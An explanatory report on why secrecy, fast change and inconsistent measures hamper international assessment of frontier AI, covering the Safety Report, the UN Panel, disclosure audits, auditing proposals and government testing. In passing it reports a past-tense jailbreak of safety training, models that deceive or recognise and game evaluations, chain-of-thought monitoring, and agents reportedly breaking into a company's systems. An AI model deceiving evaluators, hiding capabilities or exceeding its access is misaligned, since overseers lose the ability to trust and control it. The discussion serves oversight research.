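# Why secrecy, speed and the lack of shared measures hinder international assessment of frontier AI

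## Who assesses frontier AI across borders, and what they say stands in the way

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. In an international assessment, experts from many countries report to many governments on what these systems can do and what risks they pose. There are two main assessments. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026.

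Both bodies synthesise published research, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science, and do not test AI systems themselves. The UK government named the IPCC as an inspiration for the Safety Report's rules. Their assessments therefore depend on what companies, governments and testers choose to release, how long a result stays true, and whether two results with the same name measure the same thing.

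### How a test result reaches a government

Much of the evidence starts as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare AI systems. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of doctoral-level science questions, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. The Panel reports that the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026.

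A model's test score depends partly on the harness, the software that runs the model during the test and sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. Suppose a model fixes a software bug in 30% of independent attempts. That same model scores 30% if the harness allows one attempt and 83% if it allows five and counts any success.

Testers also differ in elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out a system's best performance. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have missed what the model could do. It is therefore much easier to show that a system has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one.

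The last term, time horizon, means the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the evidence that Bengio and colleagues had for their 2026 edition, the best systems succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes. These time horizons differ by a factor of about five, so a figure means little without its success rate.

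This finding shows how evidence can lose information as it is passed on. It began with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and worked out the task length at which the models' success rate fell to 50% or 80%. Some information was missing from the start. The tasks are well-specified software jobs, so the result doesn't show how the same systems handle messier work. METR also can't test a model it has no access to, and leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public.

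METR published its results, but much testing happens inside the companies that build the models. The Panel writes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Most developers also neither track nor disclose contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, so outsiders often can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

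Working a finding into an assessment adds further delay. The 2026 Safety Report drew on evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, so its newest evidence was already about two months old. Summarising also loses detail. In the chapter on capabilities, Bengio and colleagues give both time horizons with their success rates. In the list of key developments at the front, which a busy official is more likely to read, they write that AI agents can "reliably complete" some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. They omit the 80% success rate there, and a reader would hardly guess that "reliably" allows for one failure in five.

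Government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies review the draft before release. Industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so firms commented on an assessment of their own products. These firms know the most about the systems and can add information, but they are free to withhold it. A government nominee may also know of a government test and be unable to mention it. The UK's rules for the first edition made openness subject to government confidentiality and security classification.

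Governments usually can't check the assessments they read. According to the Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models themselves. The executive summary of the Panel's *Preliminary Report* (page 9) includes a version of the time-horizon finding: by one study's measurements, the length of software tasks the best systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over a year, that range means anything from slightly more than threefold growth to eightfold growth. An official planning for next year would want to know which rate to expect, but can't work it out from the summary.

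### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared scientific account of advanced AI, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. An interim version appeared on 17 May 2024, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page. The first full edition followed in January 2025. The second came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, and was announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026).

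In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl said in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up with the field, and they released a shorter Key Update the same day. That first update, which the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) page dates to 15 October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, subtitled *Technical Safeguards and Risk Management*, came out on 25 November. The team had therefore updated its first edition twice within eleven months, and it published a full replacement ten weeks after the second update.

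More than 30 people write the report, and over 100 experts contribute to it. Its Expert Advisory Panel has one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The 2026 panel includes a nominee from China but none from the US government, although US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, against 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Researchers at American universities do help write the report.

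The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which officials wrote for the first edition, sets out the procedures. The chair picks the writing group and has the final say on scope and wording. Nominees comment on drafts, and the chair and secretariat try to bring them to consensus. If they can't agree, the chair decides, and nominees who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too quickly to wait for it. They make no policy recommendations. After publication, nominees are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page.

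The UK provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. Bengio's institute, Mila in Quebec, shares the work on the 2026 edition. The UK government (2025) said its role would last until participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) give it 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and keep doing so once appointed. The mandate excludes military AI.

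Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Inquirer reported that the Trump administration called the selection nontransparent. Two members come from the United States and two from China. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs: Bengio again, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. They had four months to prepare the *Preliminary Report* before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other parties, and released it in time, on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

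The resolution also lets the Panel publish thematic briefs when it sees a need. In July the members planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, among other subjects. A more urgent subject arose that month when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September 2026 the Panel presented a report to the General Assembly on AI agents and the loss of human control. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio as saying that the conditions for loss of control had now come together in a real system.

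In February the Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, had said that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. Part of the apparent reversal seven months later comes from a difference in definitions. The Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Panel's September definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is a much easier condition to meet. A government comparing the two documents would need to account for this before concluding anything about how fast the danger grew.

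The two bodies' procedures compare as follows.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 |
| Subject | Capabilities, emerging risks at the frontier, and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military domain |
| Authors | The chair and a writing team of over 30 | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints |
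| Review | Nominees of 29 countries and three organisations, plus researchers, companies and civil society | The members themselves, who may consult outside experts |
| Last word | The chair | Broad consensus among the members |
| Dissent | A footnote or appendix, under the rules for the first edition | No member has to endorse every point |
| Recommendations | None | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
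| Frequency | Two full editions and two Key Updates since January 2025 | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |

Governments influence the two assessments at different stages. For the Safety Report, they nominate reviewers, who can object to the text but not block it. For the UN Panel, they approve the authors, but the findings need no UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but they don't do this for either AI assessment. This probably makes both AI assessments faster to produce, but it also means that no government has committed itself to any sentence in them.

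Both bodies stay out of policy in principle, though the UN Panel comes closer to it. On page 43 of the *Preliminary Report*, its members call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. They don't tell anyone to build it, but a reader could reasonably take this as a suggestion.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups say policymakers face what they call the evidence dilemma, because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. Bengio and colleagues describe both risks. The Panel mentions only the danger of waiting, warning on page 10 of the *Preliminary Report* that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to decide.

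Some current rules decide which models need extra risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve a model by having it use more computing power while it answers, which these rules don't count. The rules were reasonable when officials wrote them, but they may now miss some of the systems they were meant to cover.

With biological weapons, waiting for proof looked worse than acting without it. In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that they would help novices develop such weapons. The developers had no proof that the models would help, but released them with additional safeguards anyway. Nobody yet knows how much the material side of making a weapon still hinders a novice.

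How serious the dilemma is depends on why the evidence is missing. Some evidence will only emerge with time. The effect on jobs is an example, and it may not be settled soon. The Panel cites a relative employment decline of roughly 15% among young American workers in exposed occupations, but also Danish data showing effects near zero. Other evidence already exists but is held inside companies. If a government lacks a developer's internal test results, a disclosure rule could give it access without any new science. China, the European Union and the United States have all called for measures to speed up the supply of evidence and have begun to introduce them, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Bengio and colleagues consider these measures too recent to judge.

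### What the assessors say stands in the way

The 2026 Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, gives the fullest diagnosis. It sorts ten challenges into four categories: gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. The Panel's list, on page 15 of the *Preliminary Report*, is narrower, with six problems that all concern the assessment of AI systems as such.

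The scientific gaps start with training, where developers optimise a model for a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want. They cannot reliably explain why the model then produces a given output. They can't rely on testing instead, because of what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it behaves in use. In one study that they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

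Five of the Panel's six problems are reasons such tests fail. First, a model may have memorised the answers. Second, a growing number of benchmarks are saturated, meaning that leading systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Third, models may mislead people about what they know or plan. Fourth, they may be able to tell that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model with both of these traits could hide a dangerous capability during testing. Fifth, agents carry out long tasks with tools and without direct oversight, and several agents together can produce failures that a test of one agent won't reveal.

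The Panel is more certain about deception by AI models than Bengio and colleagues are. It writes that people increasingly observe deception in practice, but the only reference in that paragraph is a literature survey from 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave false information to complete a task or behaved differently in training and in deployment, and add that experimental results may not carry over to real use. The evidence the two groups cite seems to support the more cautious wording better, at least for the period before the summer of 2026.

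Bengio and colleagues agree almost completely with the Panel about secrecy. The Panel's remaining problem is that developers know things about their systems that outsiders do not. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and without independent testing of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". Bengio and colleagues add that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an outside scientist can't simply repeat the work. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details of their training data, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but point out that withholding these details can also hide the use of unlicensed material.

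The other two categories explain why the gaps persist. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and much of the harm from a faulty system falls on people who never bought it. Governments face a similar choice when they suspect that other countries will not slow down. Speed adds to the difficulty, because the best systems improve from month to month while major legislation usually takes years.

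The Panel suggests testing systems on real tasks, looking inside models, and monitoring them after release. It concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". But each remedy faces the same obstacles, as the Panel partly admits. Few organisations have paid for the more realistic tests. The most promising methods for looking inside a closed model require access that only its developer can grant, and developers have no common standard for sharing data on how people use their systems.

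The two international bodies share members, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Report and members of the Panel. The Panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report for its central claim about developer goodwill. The diagnoses are informed judgements by people who know the field well, and most can be checked against other evidence. If companies withhold as much as the assessors say, audits of their published documents should show it. If findings expire within months, the dates and scores of successive tests should show that too. If measurement is as poor as both bodies believe, two competent teams testing the same model should sometimes get different results.

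## What companies disclose: audits of published documents

Outsiders can check the complaint about secrecy without access to a company by listing what people would need to know about a model, searching what its developer has published, and counting the gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for 13 companies, which averaged 41 points out of 100. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses, so they include frontier AI and many weaker models.

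### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including tests of its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover its use after release and the company's policies. For example, a company earns the point for risk evaluation only if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results at release.

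The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven filled in a report on their leading model, and the researchers compiled reports from public documents for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part. Two people scored each item independently and agreed on 89% of items. The companies could then contest their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points, so some of the information counted was published in response to the audit.

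IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Among the large US developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Companies disclosed little about their training data, and none adequately reported the extent of contamination.

Companies earned 32% of the available points on risk. Twelve of the 13 published results on their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published enough for others to repeat its risk tests. The other nine companies may also have tested their models. A company gets a zero whether it tested and published the results a month after release, tested and published nothing, or never tested. An international assessor reading the documents on release day couldn't tell these cases apart either.

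The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The 17-point drop since 2024 is misleading, partly because four companies added to the list since then averaged about 22. Among eight companies whose scores for both years appear in the 2025 edition, the average fell by six points, from about 53 to about 47. This comparison still combines changes in disclosure with changes in the index, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter.

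Some companies became less open on identical questions. OpenAI named the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Several leading developers seem to have become more secretive, though the Index can't show exactly how much. The scores also describe models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

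### What companies promised the White House

Low transparency might matter less if companies were privately keeping their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of this. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies on matters such as testing, security and information sharing. Apple signed in 2024. The wording was often vague. For instance, companies committed "generally" to protecting children without saying what would count as doing so.

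The researchers turned the commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and searched the companies' own documents up to 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, because they had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) direct access to their models. All 16 companies had joined a consortium that the institute ran, but the researchers found no evidence that non-public information passed through it. The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a model, and 11 of them scored zero.

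A zero here doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company could keep the others without publishing any evidence. High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make neither received the points automatically. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the items, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

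### Test results without an argument

Companies that publish safety tests often don't explain how the results support their conclusions, so readers can't check those conclusions. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to its threshold for high biological risk but had not crossed it. It gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and on three its model matched or beat human experts. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the model was below the threshold, but it didn't explain them or say what result would have changed its conclusion. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.

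The published scores may also be too low. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation (methods for drawing out what a model can do), performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta couldn't have established that from its tests. Google DeepMind once raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Developers publish too little about their elicitation for outsiders to know how common such gaps are.

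Reporting has since improved in places. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. All three companies now publish results on this, and OpenAI reported a notable decline for GPT-6 Astra, a result it had little marketing reason to publish. Anthropic defines its measures differently from the other two, so assessors can't directly compare its results with theirs.

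Companies also revise their safety commitments. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of successive versions. The developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even vaguely. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment.

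These figures need some caution because Zhu worked alone and an AI model did the first round of coding. The share of weakenings is also probably a little high, because his rules counted a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening. The problem varies a lot between companies. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison showing every change for recent revisions of its main framework, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

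### What a disclosure score cannot show

All these audits score what a company has published, and the scorers can't check inside the company whether it is true. A company could earn a point by describing a security programme it doesn't run, or earn nothing for an excellent programme it hasn't disclosed. The Index therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of companies by safety.

An audit's result also depends on which questions it asks and which model it examines. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU AI Act calls for, and the average was 64%. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, whose weights anyone can download, got 74%, while OpenAI got 35% on the Index, which judged its closed model o3. Both scores can be right because the models and questions were different. A company might document one model thoroughly and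 another barely at all, and *ES-Trace* (2026) points out that indices that score whole companies generally don't establish whether a document describes a particular model or release.

The largest blind spot is the models that companies use internally but have not released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer runs many systems at once, including research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the leading public model could be correct and still miss the company's most dangerous system. Staff could already be using that system to write code or do research while the published documents describe its predecessor. This gap is serious for international assessors, whose readers want warning of what is coming.

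### Why firms stay silent

According to a well-known argument in economics, firms with something good to report should reveal it even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose buyers can't see how safe a product is, but its maker can prove it. Products' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If every firm is silent, buyers expect 50, so every firm with a score above 50 would do better by proving it.

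Once those firms have disclosed, buyers know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 50, and expect 25 from them. Firms above 25 now want to disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until every firm except the worst gains by disclosing, and buyers treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

A cost of disclosure stops it partway. Say disclosure costs 20, and let *t* be the quality of the firm that is just undecided. It gets *t* − 20 if it discloses. If it stays silent, buyers group it with all the firms below it, whose average quality is *t*/2. The two are equal when

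*t* − 20 = *t*/2, so *t* = 40.

A firm with a quality of 60 gets 40 by disclosing and 20 by staying silent, so it discloses. A firm with a quality of 30 gets only 10 by disclosing, so it stays silent. Forty percent of firms therefore stay silent, even though each of them could prove its quality. In this example, the quality above which firms disclose is always twice the cost of disclosing, and at a cost of 50 no firm gains from disclosing.

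In the model, silent firms are worse on average, but their quality ranges from 0 to 40, so outsiders can infer little about any one firm from its silence. They can infer even less if disclosure costs differ between firms. A firm with a quality of 90 and an unusually high disclosure cost of 75 would get 15 by disclosing and about 20 by staying silent. A developer with valuable secrets might therefore stay silent even if it is very careful.

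One cost of disclosure for AI companies is legal liability. Wan and colleagues note that publishing a model's risks could invite lawsuits from customers the model later harms. Information about training data could also help copyright holders, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A company can stand to lose far more from a single disclosure than it would gain in sales.

Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets. Google told the Index's researchers that figures for training compute, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help competitors reconstruct its approach. Anthropic said the information was proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most, which fits the idea that companies at the frontier have more to lose. Another reason for withholding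 information is the risk of misuse, since a detailed account of how a safeguard works may help someone defeat it.

The paperwork for disclosure is probably a small burden. Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that companies already know when they plan to train a model, how much computing power they expect to use and who will test it. Writing this down would cost a tiny fraction of what they spend on the training run.

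Costs only partly explain how much companies disclose. IBM earned all 34 points for information about what goes into its model, which shows that a company can disclose all of it and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of one of its models at about $10 million, so it may have had less to protect than a developer spending hundreds of millions. Wan and colleagues think the wide variation among companies mostly reflects how much each one values transparency.

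The unravelling argument also holds only if the audience notices silence and can verify what a firm says. AI companies' ordinary customers mostly do neither. Business customers have more reason to ask, because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, and the three highest scorers on the Index all sell mainly to businesses. A developer may also be silent because it never ran a test, and outsiders can't tell this apart from silence about a bad result.

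### The case for withholding

The best reason to withhold information is that a company can't choose who reads what it publishes, and can't take it back. If a developer finds that its model helps with some steps in making a biological weapon, a report detailed enough for UN scientists to check the finding could also show an attacker which steps the model is good at. Companies already leave details out of their published accounts of chemical and biological threats for this reason. Publishing test questions carries a different risk, contamination, in which the questions end up in a model's training data and can inflate its scores.

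Developers aren't entirely free to release some information. Privacy law restricts access to certain datasets, export controls may prevent foreigners from seeing some technical material, and governments may have shared information in confidence. A rule requiring developers to publish everything could therefore make the public better informed but also less safe.

This argument is strong for operational details, but companies withhold much more than it justifies. A company could say whether it tested for biological risk before release, who ran the tests, and what kind of result would have stopped the release, without giving an attacker much help. Eight of the Index's 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, even published some description of how they prevent the theft of model weights. Wan and colleagues think companies can provide this level of detail with little or no loss of security.

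Companies have accepted the distinction in principle. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to be open about their safety work except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", as appropriate. For security, Belfield suggests that a company tell the public whether it considers its protection adequate, and describe the specific measures to its government. He also suggests that companies share the expected dates of training runs, so that government testers can have staff ready when a model is finished.

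However, the phrase "as appropriate" leaves the decision with the company, and the only government mentioned is its home government. A developer could therefore keep its Seoul promise without telling any other country anything it hadn't published.

### Confidential access for auditors

Many industries handle the same conflict by letting an independent auditor see confidential records and publish a conclusion. In the model above, if proving quality to an auditor reduced the cost of disclosure from 20 to 5, only firms with quality below 10 would stay silent, instead of all those below 40. The gain depends on buyers trusting the auditor, because those who don't will still treat the company as silent.

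Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a frontier AI developer's safety claims and examine the whole company, including its internal models, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. The auditors would work in secure environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests. The proposal also includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

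| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the company's interface and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
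| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Sloppy safety practice; selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |
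| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditors largely take the company's word for things they haven't tested. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the company's tests and check whether it followed its release rules. They would also examine its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. The safety case would supply the reasoning that published evaluation reports often lack.

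AAL-4 matters most for relations between states. It is meant to provide "treaty-grade" confirmation, good enough for countries that expect each other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues mention verifying an agreement between the United States and China as a possible use. Nobody could carry out such an audit in January 2026. Only AAL-1 had been tried, for example in METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

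The proposal has weaknesses, several of which its authors discuss. Companies change their systems constantly, so an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks unless someone keeps monitoring the systems. An auditor who depends on a few large clients may judge them too leniently, as happened before the collapse of the energy company Enron. Auditors also currently need a company's permission for any access. Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that could carry out the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the idea as well as relevant experience. The proposal's cost figures are rough estimates.

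In this proposal, the full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version, so a UN scientist would still have to trust the auditor. But a statement that outsiders had repeated a company's tests and got the same results would be much more useful than the unexplained scores available now.

### What the law compels, and who receives it

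The European Union has the broadest requirements. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice gives companies one way to comply. Its signatories maintain a safety framework and send each update to the AI Office, and the Code encourages them to consider publishing what they document. When Wan and colleagues wrote, seven of the Index's 13 companies had signed the whole Code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, but the Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU.

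These duties began in August 2025, and penalties became available a year later. The Commission can demand specific information and fine a company that refuses or gives a misleading answer. In August 2026 it issued binding requests for information. The unravelling model assumes that a company can choose to stay silent, but a company that receives such a request can't withhold the information from the Commission without risking a fine. Other readers benefit only if the Commission shares what it learns.

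California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu objects that readers need a list of the changes as well as the reasons for them. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, though they may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

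The California law also covers unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. Officials could therefore learn of a risk before a model is released. But developers have to send only a summary of their own assessment, and the state's public records law exempts these summaries.

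From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. A developer may soon have to report incidents to several American states, each with its own deadlines and definitions. If it reports an incident late to one state, the others could learn of it even later.

Foreign governments have no general right to the confidential part. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only under an agreement that protects it. This provision doesn't cover a scientific panel, which is not a regulator. California's law lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government and to other state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments or international bodies. An official in Nairobi or Jakarta can read a developer's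 framework, its training-data summary and its redacted release report, while the supporting documents stay with the company or with regulators in Brussels and Sacramento.

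## What governments keep to themselves

The UK and US governments hold evidence about frontier AI that no company publishes. Their institutes test models themselves, often before release and sometimes with safeguards removed, so they can check developers' claims. Other countries and international assessors see little of what the institutes find.

### What the institutes have tested and published

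By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 leading models in about two years. Until then it had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Exceptions included results for four language models, which staff had reported by the time they wrote the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, before February 2025.

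The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across those two years, contains only a selection of aggregated results. For example, models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. A government can use these figures to see how fast the skill is improving, but not to judge a particular system. In another test, of two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the biological safeguards of one as those of the other. The institute calls the better-protected model "Model B", so a ministry choosing between the two can't tell which one that is.

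Averages also lose information. Five models average 50% if they all score 50%, or if one scores 90% and the other four score 40% each. Anyone who has to warn other governments about the most capable system needs to know that one model scored 90%.

The American counterpart is CAISI, which the administration renamed CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. The British and American totals aren't comparable, because the UK counts models while CAISI counts evaluations and may have tested one model several times. NIST didn't list the models or say how many of the results CAISI had published.

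A month later, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also told it to take down the May announcement. CAISI kept testing internally but still wasn't publishing in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials as saying the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could now alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry.

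Some of the centre's work still comes out through partners. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI, along with results for roughly 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that typical accuracy was about 50% and the best was about 67%. But this was a company's study using a new test, and it didn't include CAISSI's conclusions about any model the centre had examined before release.

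The executive order asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by early August and kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

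Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework documents and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed very little. The White House cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An assessor who knew a model had passed the American review therefore couldn't say what standard it had met.

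### What reaches other governments

The UK shares some findings abroad. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's results as feeding into its regular work with national security partners and "international counterparts", but doesn't name the counterparts or describe what they receive. The UK institute also has a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart, and the two had begun testing models together before 2025.

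NIST's description of CAISI's company agreements covers sharing within the US government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, some of which can happen in classified settings. The description doesn't mention foreign governments, so it's unclear whether the agreements allow CAISI to share anything with them.

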